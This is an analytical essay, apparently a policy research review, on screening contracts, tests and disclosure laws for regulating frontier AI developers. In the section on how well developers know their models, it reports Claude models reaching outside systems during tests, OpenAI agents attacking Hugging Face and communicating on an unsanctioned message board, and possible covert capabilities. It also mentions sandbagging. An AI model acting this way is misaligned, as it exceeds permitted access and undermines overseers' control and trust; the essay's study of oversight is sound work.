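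Across capability levels, a test lets the regulator assign scopes that it could not assign with fees alone. For example, no fees could hold a developer with *c* = 8 and *r* = 2 to scope 1 while giving scope 1.25 to a safer one with *c* = 5 and *r* = 1. If the narrower scope is open only to developers that can prove a capability of 8, the regulator can charge 3.12 for it and 4 for the wider one. The riskier developer then keeps 2.88 from the narrow option and slightly less from the wide one, so it chooses the narrow one. The safer developer would also prefer the narrow option at that price, but its model can't pass the test.

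All of this assumes that the regulator tests once and then keeps its promises. A 2026 commentary on Bergemann and colleagues' work, published on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, objects that evaluation followed by deployment is a slow loop that runs only once, whereas a governance system should keep correcting itself. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is static and that a designer might want to change the rules after seeing what an agent does. But a developer that expects passing a test to lead to tighter limits later has a reason to hide its model's capability from the start.

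## What have models of AI regulation by menu found?

Passing a hard test proves that a model is capable. Safety is harder to prove, because a dangerous model can pass a finite test by luck and a safe one can fail. Several proposals for AI regulation would therefore make developers back their claims with money. They differ mainly in their assumptions about what the developer knows and what the regulator can measure.

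### Licences as bets

In the model by Singh and colleagues, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and gets a licence whose value depends on how well its AI model does on test data. Suppose the fee is 15, and the licence is worth 250 if the AI model passes a test and nothing if it fails. The provider breaks even on average if its chance of passing is 6%. A provider whose unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing would expect to lose money, so it stays out.

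But if the licence were worth 500, the break-even chance would fall to 3% and the same provider would apply. A 5% error rate is normal in science, but as the market becomes more valuable, a regulator has to make its tests stricter or charge more for entry.

In this model, a provider's type is a distribution of evidence, meaning how often its AI model produces each possible test result. The regulator sees only a sample of those results. It offers a menu of licences, each of which sets how much the provider may earn after each result, up to a cap. The regulator wants every compliant provider, and no other, to find a licence worth more than the fee on average.

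When evidence arrives over time, the licence can work like a series of bets. Suppose the rule is that more than 90% of a model's answers must be acceptable. The licence starts with a value of 15, and before each answer the provider chooses how much of that value to bet. For example, with one size of bet, an acceptable answer raises the licence's value by 5.6% and an unacceptable one halves it. If exactly 90% of answers are acceptable, the expected value stays at 15, and if fewer are, it falls. A provider with 95% acceptable answers would typically reach the cap of 250 after about 170 answers.

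In general, if an answer scores *h* and the required average is *τ*, a bet of size *λ* multiplies the licence's value by

*1 + λ(h − τ)*.

A non-compliant provider has an average score of at most *τ*, so its expected multiplier is never above 1, even if it changes the size of its bet in response to earlier results. A compliant provider can always find a bet small enough for the licence to grow in the long run.

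Compliant providers enter and the rest don't, so entry is a truthful sign of compliance, but it doesn't show how safe a compliant provider is. With one answer left and the cap out of reach, a provider that maximises its expected earnings would bet as much as it could, whether 91% or 99% of its answers were acceptable. The regulator also sees the test results, so it can verify part of what the provider implied by entering.

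### Why a checklist can be unenforceable

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can admit all compliant providers and deter all others exactly when the non-compliant set is closed and convex. This set contains all the evidence distributions that break the rule. It is closed if it includes its own border, and convex if any random mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant.

A checklist can easily break the second condition. Suppose harmful answers and needless refusals must each stay below 10%:

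| Service | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Meets both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 12% | 2% | No |
| Model H | 2% | 12% | No |
| Each request goes to G or H at random | 7% | 7% | Yes |

A provider with two failing models can therefore pass without improving either.

If each licence depends on a single test result, the regulator can't solve this by redesigning the licences. The mixture's expected earnings are then the average of what G and H would earn. If a licence is worth 16 to the mixture, it must be worth at least 16 to G or to H, so at least one failing model can recover the fee of 15. A provider with one good model that had a 7% rate of each error would produce the same evidence as the mixture. The regulator must therefore either turn this provider away too or let in a failing model.

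When the non-compliant set is closed and convex, the regulator doesn't face this choice. For any compliant provider, the regulator can then score the test results so that this provider has a higher average than every non-compliant one. It can rescale this score into a licence that earns non-compliant providers no more than the fee and the compliant one slightly more.

Singh and colleagues describe mixing as a way to bypass the rules, but whether it is one depends on what the rules are for. Users of the mixed service get harmful answers only 7% of the time. If the regulator cares only about the two error rates, the mixture is as good as a single model with the same rates.

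The checklist is also easier to enforce when a licence depends on many answers. Suppose the licence pays 250 if at most 84 of 1,000 independent answers are harmful and at most 84 are needless refusals. A model with a 10% rate of either error has only about a 5% chance of passing, which is too low to recover the fee. The service with a 7% rate of each error would pass more than nine times out of ten. Services closer to the limits would need other licences on the menu.

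The theorem still applies to a provider that tosses a coin once and then uses the same model for the entire test. Before the toss, its average error rates are both 7%, so it formally meets the checklist. But its expected earnings are the average of G's and H's, so no menu can admit it and deter both G and H. A regulator can avoid the problem by writing the rule so that such a provider doesn't comply.

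If it can't, Singh and colleagues suggest treating every mixture of failing models as failing. In the example, harmful answers and refusals would then have to total less than 10%. This rule is enforceable, but it excludes a model with 6% of each, which comfortably met the original limits. Another option is a limit on an average, which always satisfies the condition. For instance, a regulator could use a weighted average of accuracy across groups of people instead of accuracy for the worst-served group.

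### Testing the licences

In the first of three experiments by Singh and colleagues, test results fell into three categories, and the regulator had banned three patterns of results. Each pattern put 35% of results in each of two categories and 30% in the third. A provider that chose among the banned patterns at random produced equal shares of all three categories. The provider got a valuable licence when the regulator compared these results with each banned pattern separately, but not when it compared them with all mixtures of the patterns.

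The second experiment used Waterbirds, a standard set of images for studying models that rely on misleading clues. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a model can do well by using the background instead of the bird. The researchers compared an ordinary model with one trained to do well on every combination of bird and background. They used 300 results to set up the test. The second model's licence then grew to the cap of 250, while the ordinary model's licence never recovered the fee of 15.

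The third was a simulation of a fairness rule, under which the rates of favourable decisions for two groups had to differ by less than 0.6. Providers with a gap of 0.45 entered, but those with a gap of 0.5 stayed out even though they complied. The licence depended on how often decisions differed between a pair of people, one from each group, and that rate is higher than the gap between the groups. With the rates used in the simulation, a gap of 0.5 produces differing decisions 58% of the time, which leaves the provider very little to gain from betting.

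In the experiments, the licences behaved as the theory predicts, but no company had to decide whether to pay a fee. The theory assumes that providers know their own evidence distribution and maximise expected earnings. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that real providers may be cautious or may coordinate, and that high entry costs could favour large companies. They also note that a developer can satisfy narrow tests while its model keeps harmful capabilities. The test results would then be genuine but a poor measure of the risk.

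### Letting developers choose their test

The licences above sort providers into two groups. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) shows how a regulator could learn more by offering several tests with different stakes. Its examples come from drug trials and research, but the model also fits AI safety.

Each agent privately knows *q*, the probability that its proposal doesn't work. For an AI developer, *q* could be the probability that its model is unsafe. Each option on the menu consists of a test, a cost that the developer pays upfront, and a reward for passing.

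Suppose a lenient test passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, while a strict test passes 80% and 5%. The regulator charges 140 for the lenient test and pays 200 for passing it. It charges 50 for the strict test and pays 100. The developers' expected profits are:

| Developer's belief | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that the model is unsafe | 35 | 22.5 |
| 40% chance that the model is unsafe | −10 | 0 |

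The more confident developer chooses the lenient test because it expects to win the larger reward. The less confident one is better off with the strict test, where it has less to lose. The regulator also wants this split, since a lenient test is riskier when the model is more likely to be unsafe.

Shi and colleagues describe every menu that separates agents in this way. If *G(q)* is the expected profit of an agent with belief *q*, then *G* must be convex, decreasing and never negative, with a strict form of convexity so that each agent prefers its own option. Any such function gives a workable menu. Its slope at *q* must satisfy

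*G′(q) = −R × (chance that a good proposal passes − chance that a bad one passes)*,

where *R* is the reward for passing the test meant for *q*. This is the envelope formula from the one-trait model. The difference is that the regulator can't set payoffs directly, and has to work through the test's pass rates.

In the example, both tests are 75 percentage points more likely to pass a safe model than an unsafe one. If the rewards were equal, a more pessimistic belief would lower the value of both tests by the same amount, and all developers would rank the tests in the same order. The regulator therefore needs different rewards. Shi and colleagues find more generally that fixing the reward restricts which types the regulator can separate.

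The regulator can separate the developers while giving the confident one little extra profit. If the strict test were the only option, the confident developer would make 22.5. The regulator could raise the cost of the lenient test to just under 152.5, and this developer would still choose it and make barely more than 22.5. Shi and colleagues prove that this holds generally, because the regulator can reward confident agents with an easier test instead of more money. The regulator can match the error rates it could achieve if it knew every agent's belief, even without knowing how common each type is.

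The choice of test is truthful and separating, but it reveals only the developer's belief about whether its model is safe. A developer that wrongly thinks its model is safe will take the lenient test. The test then checks the model itself, with known error rates, and the developer loses money if the model fails.

The regulator has to know how often a test passes safe models and how often it passes unsafe ones. Shi and colleagues also assume that agents can influence the test results only by choosing whether to take part and which test to take. Both assumptions are reasonable for a well-run drug trial. But for a test of dangerous AI capabilities, nobody knows the pass rates for dangers that have not yet occurred, and the second assumption assumes away sandbagging.

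The menu also depends on *q* being the only private trait. Suppose approval is worth an extra 100 to one developer because it expects to earn more from its model. If this developer thinks there is a 40% chance its model is unsafe, it expects to make 55 from the lenient test and 50 from the strict one, so it chooses the lenient test. The regulator then mistakes it for a developer that thinks the chance is 10%. The regulator is most likely to make this mistake with valuable models, which may also be the most capable.

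### Two regulatory tracks

In a March 2026 article for The Wall Street Journal, the economist Roland Fryer argued for a simpler menu. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, he describes the regulator's basic problem as asymmetric information and warns that uniform rules can backfire. He works with companies that have dropped hiring algorithms because of legal risk, even though the algorithms chose people more on merit than human judgment alone did.

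Fryer proposes two tracks. A company on track A opens its systems fully to a certified auditor and gets lighter compliance requirements in return. A company on track B keeps its systems private but is strictly liable for any harm, with penalties that match the damage to society. Safe companies should choose A because they have little to fear from an auditor, while companies that are hiding something should choose B because they would face ruin under A.

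The article doesn't include a formal model, but a simple one shows what its argument requires. Let *r* be the chance that an AI model has a serious flaw, which would cause harm of 100. On track A, the developer pays 5 for an audit that finds 80% of serious flaws, and the penalty for a flaw the auditor finds is 250. Its expected cost is therefore 5 + 200*r*. On track B, the developer pays ordinary compliance costs of 20 and is liable for the harm, so its expected cost is 20 + 100*r*. The developer chooses A if *r* is below 15%.

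The sorting works only if track B carries ordinary compliance costs as well as liability. If track B consisted only of liability, a perfectly safe developer would expect to pay nothing there and would have no reason to let in an auditor. Sorting also requires the penalty on track A to rise faster with risk than the liability on track B.

If *r* is the only private trait, the choice of track is truthful and tells the regulator which side of 15% the developer is on. Adding a second private trait weakens the inference, as the last two rows show:

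| Developer | Expected cost on A | Expected cost on B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 5% | 15 | 25 | A |
| *r* = 30% | 65 | 50 | B |
| *r* = 5%, would lose 15 by showing its trade secrets | 30 | 25 | B |
| *r* = 30%, can't pay penalties or damages above 40 | 14.6 | 32 | A |

A regulator that takes choosing the auditor as a sign of safety would misjudge two kinds of developer. One has a safe model but avoids the auditor because it has valuable secrets. The other chooses the auditor despite having a risky model, because it has little money and no penalty can take more than it has. Requiring a bond upfront would deal with the developer that has little money, but not the one with secrets.

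Track A is still useful when the sorting fails, because the auditor checks the developer's claims directly and would find most flaws in the fourth developer's model. On track B nobody checks anything until harm occurs, so the proposal offers verification only for companies that volunteer for it.

### When developers' beliefs are private

Liability on track B works only as well as the developer's forecast of what it will have to pay. Guerreiro and colleagues found that optimistic developers are too willing to release their systems even under full liability. A tax on harm to others (a Pigouvian tax) can be set in advance, but it then needs a correction for the developer's private belief.

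Suppose the regulator expects each user of a system to cause harm of 3 to the public and 1 to the developer, but the developer thinks it will suffer only 0.2. The right tax is 3.8 per user, which covers the public harm of 3 and the 0.8 that the developer overlooks. If the developer claims to share the regulator's view, it pays only 3. It would then want to release any system that earns more than 3.2 per user, although society would be better off without those that earn less than 4.

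A simple tax per user can still lead to the right decision on a full release. By then, the regulator has seen any results from the limited first release and knows whether a wider one is expected to benefit society. It can set the tax at zero if a benefit is expected and at the full price otherwise. The tax fails at the first stage, where it has to lead to a limited release of the right size.

The size of the best test depends on a ratio, *Λ*. This is the expected gain per person from knowing the results before the full release, divided by the expected loss per test user, with each weighted by the importance of its period. If *N* people could eventually use the system and *κ* test users would be enough to learn about the harm for certain, the best number of test users is

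*κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))*,

or *κ* if that is smaller. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the chance of learning depends on the size of the test.

For example, suppose *N* is 1 million, *κ* is 10,000 and *α* is ½. If society's *Λ* is 0.01, the best test has 2,500 users and a 50% chance of revealing the harm. An optimistic developer underestimates the loss from testing, so its *Λ* is higher. If it were 0.02, the developer would want 10,000 test users. A tax would make the test smaller, but developers with different beliefs would generally choose tests of different sizes under the same tax, so a regulator with one tax can at best be right on average.

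Under Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage policy, the regulator would instead cap this test at 2,500 users and decide on the full release from the results. No developer in the model is more pessimistic than society, so every developer wants at least 2,500 users and tests with exactly that many. This policy achieves the best outcome, judged by society's beliefs.

The mechanism is a menu with a single option, so it doesn't separate developers. It is truthful only in the sense that they have nothing to gain from lying. All of the regulator's information comes from the test. The test is a strong form of verification for harm that a limited release can reveal, because the regulator observes the system in use.

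The result favours caps over taxes proportional to the number of users, but not over every tax. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax could achieve the same outcome by confiscating the revenue of any developer that departed from the best test size. They also show that if a developer's taxes can't exceed its sales revenue, the cap still works but charging for harm after it happens fails, even if everyone has the same beliefs, because developers ignore damage they could never pay for.

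This approach works less well if a release can't be reversed, for example because the developer has published the model for anyone to download. Test results would then come too late to be useful, so the best policy is to allow or forbid the release at the start. The regulator also needs to know how much users value the system and how quickly a test reveals harm.

Staged release is already common in some areas. Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 financial regulators now let firms test products on a limited number of customers, an approach Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced in 2015. Their AI example is Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release. Anthropic chose that limit itself, so the example doesn't show how a developer would respond if a regulator set one.

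### Competing on measured safety

A regulator that can itself measure compliance may not need developers to reveal anything. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers compete for a prize, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Each developer spends money to make its model more compliant, then submits the model to the regulator. The regulator scores the models and bans any that fall below a minimum. It then pairs the rest at random, and the developer with the higher score in each pair wins a prize.

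This is an all-pay auction, since the losers don't get back what they spent. With only a minimum standard, every developer would do just enough to meet it. The prize gives them a reason to do more. If meeting the minimum costs *k* and the prize is worth *v* to a developer, it spends

*k + vF(v) − ∫ F(z) dz*,

where *F(v)* is the share of competitors that value the prize less, and the integral runs from 0 to *v*. The integral is the developer's information rent from the contest, calculated as in the one-trait theory.

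Each developer has two private traits: the total value of approval and the prize together, and the share of this total that comes from the prize. Their product, *v*, is the value of the prize, and only *v* affects how much a developer spends once it has decided to enter. Suppose approval is worth 0.6 to one developer and 0.3 to another, and the prize is worth 0.2 to both. If the minimum costs 0.25 and both traits are uniformly distributed, each developer spends about 0.315. This figure is approximate because the published formula counts some developers as competitors even though they would lose money by entering. The two developers would get identical scores, from which an observer could infer the value of the prize but not the value of approval.

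Neither trait concerns risk. Bornstein and colleagues assume that compliance costs every developer the same and that the regulator can measure compliance. The regulator therefore verifies each model's score, and if the auction separates developers, it does so by how much they want the prize. If some models were harder to make safe than others, a low score could mean either that the model was hard to make safe or that its developer had little interest in winning.

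The regulator needs a single score that measures everything it cares about, and the developer's own test data must come from the same distribution as the regulator's. Averaging several requirements into one score helps because limits on an average meet Singh and colleagues' convexity condition, but it also lets a developer make up for a serious weakness in one area by doing well in another.

In simulations, the auction raised compliance by about 20% and participation by about 15% compared with a minimum standard alone. The simulations used assumed values and costs rather than data from real companies. Developers under the minimum standard received no prize, so some of the improvement may come from the extra money rather than from the competition.

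Computing power may be easier to measure than safety. *US-China AI compute disclosure* (2026), a master's thesis on a possible treaty, finds that governments would report their computing power honestly if the penalty for each misreported unit, multiplied by the chance of a perfect audit, at least equaled the gain from misreporting it. The thesis leaves the case of several private traits to future work.

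## Do present rules supply what a screening contract needs?

Before a regulator could offer real developers a menu, four conditions would have to hold. Developers would have to know how capable and risky their own models are. The fees and penalties would have to be large enough to affect their choices. The regulator would have to convince developers that it wouldn't use their choices against them later. And developers would have to find the menu worth accepting, or be unable to avoid it. Current disclosure laws already meet these conditions in part, although lawmakers didn't write them with menus in mind.

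### The duties on the books

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that the European Commission has had the power to inspect these models and fine their providers since August 2, 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026, and similar laws passed in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. For the three states, the comparison below draws on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

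| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers the main duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

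The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a good example of what the state laws require. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models.

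All four laws are uniform mandates. A developer over the threshold must provide the same reports whether its model is safe or dangerous, so any information has to come from the reports themselves.

These laws come closest to offering a menu when they let developers choose how to comply. In the EU, a provider can follow an approved code of practice or show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. An observer can't infer much about risk from these decisions, because the code also covers copyright and the routes don't differ in fees. Illinois will let developers comply through federal rules instead, but only if those rules are at least substantially equivalent to its own. The two Illinois routes should therefore cost a given developer about the same, which gives safe and risky developers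 little reason to choose differently.

Another Illinois General Assembly bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would shield developers from liability for critical harms that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could also qualify by agreeing to EU requirements or reaching an agreement with a federal agency. The bill would make screening harder, even though it looks more like a menu, because safe and dangerous developers would both want the shield, and once they had it, neither would have to pay for the accidental harm that distinguishes them.

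### How well developers know their own models

In 2026 developers repeatedly discovered things about their models that they had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. The remaining case happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, when it was gathering files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe.

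In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, point out that the facts were much worse than OpenAI's first announcements implied. They are campaigners, but the gap they describe matters for disclosure because a reader of the first announcements couldn't tell whether OpenAI knew the rest and hadn't said so, or didn't know it yet.

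Ordinary risk assessments have had problems too. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research and development. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that the report's evidence didn't support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

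Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. A blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safety classifier.

METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's August report was probably right that the risks were low, but doubted that the company could know this. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models may already have crossed the company's early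 warning threshold.

More access didn't settle the question. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also significantly uncertain about it. Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic, partly because Anthropic published it or let METR see it. It doesn't suggest that other developers know their models better.

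### When the type is only a belief

No contract can reveal more than the developer's own estimate of its model's risk. Serious incidents are too rare for the regulator to correct such estimates by comparing them with what happens. Suppose five developers all choose the option meant for a 1% annual risk of a major incident. After 20 years the regulator would have 100 developer-years of data. If the true risk were 3%, the regulator would still have a 19% chance of seeing no more than one incident.

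A menu can at least give developers a reason to investigate before they choose. Offered the lenient and strict tests from Shi and colleagues' model, a developer that sees a 25% chance that its model is unsafe would choose the lenient test and expect to make 12.5. Suppose an internal study would change its estimate to either 10% or 40%, with equal probability. At 10%, the developer would take the lenient test and expect to make 35, and at 40% it would take the strict test and break even. On average it would make 17.5, so the study is worth 5 to it.

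If each option's payoff is linear in the developer's belief, the developer's indirect utility is convex in that belief. Studying more before choosing an option can therefore never lower the developer's expected payoff, as long as it can keep the result to itself.

A duty to report whatever the developer knows can have the opposite effect. Suppose a study costs 1 and has a 20% chance of finding a flaw. If it finds one, the developer would have to report it and delay the release, at a cost of 50. The expected cost of the study is 11, so the developer will run it only if catching a flaw early saves more than 55.

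The Illinois law leaves some room for this kind of ignorance. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. These rules protect honest mistakes, but they also make it legally safer for a developer not to look too closely. A court might still find it unreasonable to avoid an obvious test. The EU deals with the problem more directly by requiring providers to test their models.

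### Is lying expensive enough?

A developer that cares only about money will report truthfully if

*dF ≥ G*,

where *d* is the probability that the regulator detects a false report, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from misreporting. For a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the EU's 3% ceiling allows a fine of up to $1.5 billion. If the chance of detection is 10%, this deters gains of up to $150 million. A state fine of $1 million deters gains of up to $100,000 at the same rate of detection.

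The gains could easily be larger. Suppose a new model would bring in a tenth of the developer's turnover, or about $417 million a month, and a false statement would avoid a one-month delay. If we count all the revenue lost in a delay as the gain, the EU would have to detect the lie 28% of the time and always impose the maximum fine to deter it. California's maximum fine for a single violation wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. Lost revenue overstates the gain, since some customers would wait and the developer would save some costs, but California's maximum fine would be enough only if the overstatement were by a factor of more than 400.

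The chance of detection also depends on how precise the statement was. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that current safety claims are often too vague to confirm or disprove. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. If a developer says only that a risk is "low", even a thorough auditor may be unable to prove it wrong. In Illinois, the state would also have to show that the statement wasn't made reasonably and in good faith. If the state finds 20% of false statements and can prove its case for half of those, *d* is only 10%.

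The Commission can also restrict access to the EU market, which is a stronger sanction than a fine. If a fifth of the developer's turnover came from Europe, three months of exclusion would cost it $2.5 billion in revenue, more than the maximum fine. But exclusion would also hurt European customers, so developers may doubt that the Commission would use it for anything but a serious violation.

Besides penalties for lying, a screening contract needs transfers that differ between honest options, such as a higher fee for a wider release. None of these laws has them. Illinois will charge large developers a fee to cover its administrative costs, but the fee doesn't depend on what they disclose about their models.

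### Harm that a developer can't pay for

Liability could make risk expensive for developers without new fees, but no developer can pay more than it has, a problem called limited liability. Suppose a developer could pay at most $100 billion, and an accident would do $1 trillion of damage. If the annual chance of an accident is 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $1 billion. A safeguard that costs $2 billion a year and halves the chance would reduce expected harm by $5 billion a year, but the developer wouldn't buy it because its own expected payments would fall by only $500 million.

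Limited liability also hides differences in severity. Suppose two developers, each able to pay $100 billion, both have a 1% chance of an accident. The first developer's accident would do $200 billion of damage and the second's would do $2 trillion. Each expects to pay $1 billion, so they will make the same choice from any menu that relies on liability. The regulator could still learn something about the probability of an accident, but not about how bad it would be. A bond has the same weakness, since a developer can't post more than it can raise.

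The state fines are tiny in comparison. The fine for a first violation in Illinois is at most $1 million, which is 0.1% of the $1 billion in damage at which a risk counts as catastrophic under the law. Latham & Watkins note that victims can't sue under the law either, although they may be able to sue under other laws.

### After the disclosure

A developer that reveals something valuable one year may face worse terms the next, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. In the two-option menu from the first example, the more capable developer (*c* = 8) could earn 9 from the broad option and 8 from the narrow one, so it chose the broad option and revealed its capability.

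Now suppose the contract lasts a year and the regulator can't commit to next year's terms. Once it knows that *c* is 8, it will charge 16 for the broad option and leave the developer with nothing. The developer can earn 9 over two years by being honest, or 16 by choosing the narrow option both times. To get an honest choice in the first year, the regulator would have to offer the broad option for free.

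With a third year, the developer could earn 24 by hiding, and even a free release wouldn't be enough. The regulator would have to pay the developer 8 to accept the broad option. But then the less capable developer would accept it too, take the money and leave the following year.

Events in the United States in 2026 gave developers reasons to expect something similar. *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026) reported in May that the Trump administration was using federal contracts to influence developers while it expanded voluntary tests before release. In June an executive order set up a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models,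 and it didn't let them return until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) sets out this sequence.

Whether or not the department relied on anything Anthropic had volunteered, developers now know that the government can respond to a capable model by taking it off the market, but they don't know what would trigger this. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria".

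The White House accord of September 29 created similar uncertainty. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes the commitments as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as telling companies to police themselves. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. A company that volunteers for an audit under the accord therefore can't be sure how the results will affect it later.

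Illinois law does more to keep disclosures confidential than to protect developers from the consequences of disclosing. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from public records requests, and officials must restrict the reports on internal use to people who need them. But the Attorney General receives the incident reports and is the only official who can sue developers for violations. The law's reporting provisions don't prevent the Attorney General from using a report in a lawsuit.

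ARI's blueprint would go further by barring penalties for a truthful disclosure alone and protecting developers that correct their own errors in good faith. But it also includes a ratchet, under which federal safety standards could never become less protective and a developer that demonstrated a stronger safeguard could prompt the regulator to require more from everyone. A developer might then choose not to disclose an expensive safeguard. The effect is weaker than in the two-developer example because competitors would also have to meet the higher standard, and a developer that could meet it cheaply might even welcome the change.

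A regulator shouldn't always commit itself. If a disclosure reveals that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a promise to leave the release terms unchanged would be dangerous to keep. The regulator can promise not to fine the developer for telling the truth while keeping the power to restrict the model. But this removes only the smaller of the developer's worries, since a month's lost revenue can far exceed a fine. Krähmer and Strausz's one-sided tests offer a way to compensate developers for restrictions, but no current law provides for such payments.

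### Opting out

When participation is voluntary, the developer sets many of the terms. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of Jurkovic and colleagues' review, although it didn't ask for any redactions. In METR's assessment of research automation, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers couldn't check how that evidence led to the conclusions.

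In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. In screening terms, Anthropic always has the outside option of ending the arrangement, and it is most likely to want to when the evaluators find something serious. Doing so would damage its reputation, and Gyges may underrate that damage, but nobody knows how large it would be.

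Legal duties are harder to avoid. The Illinois requirement to file a disclosure statement applies to any large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state, so a developer couldn't escape it by moving its head office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the Illinois, California and New York laws have in effect created a national standard. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market, and few developers would give up that many customers to avoid writing reports. A contract that charged risky developers for the harm they might cause would be much more expensive than reporting, and more of them might consider leaving.

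A developer can also keep its model inside the company. Illinois requires it to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. The law covers internal use through the safety framework and the quarterly summaries, but the developer decides what the framework commits it to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Under the preamble to the EU's Act, the duties for models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

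The more capable a model is, the more its developer can gain from using it internally. This produces countervailing incentives, and the state laws do little to change that. ARI would apply the same standards to internal and external use.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also lets developers avoid some disclosures. ARI warns that more efficient training makes computing power an imperfect measure of capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The state laws don't require a transparency report for such models.

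### The case for one rule

Given these gaps, a uniform mandate has practical advantages over a menu. Under a mandate, the regulator doesn't need to estimate how common each type of developer is. There are so few companies that it can examine each one individually. ARI proposes an oversight team for this, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

A uniform rule also makes reports comparable. Cotra thinks the field still lacks a shared understanding of the risks and of what companies do about them, and that it will eventually need common technical standards enforced across the industry. ARI proposes quarterly reports built around quantities an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI research. Developers' own estimates would only supplement these. If a company could choose which measures to report, it might choose the ones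 that made it look best.

The disadvantage is that the same limit applies to safe and risky models. The surplus lost depends on how different the developers are. In the earlier example with *c* = 6, where the two developers' models did harm of 1 and 3 per unit of scope, the best scopes of 2.5 and 1.5 produce a total surplus of 8.5. A common limit of 2 produces 8, or 94% of that. If the harms are 0 and 4 instead, the common limit still produces 8, but the best scopes produce 10.

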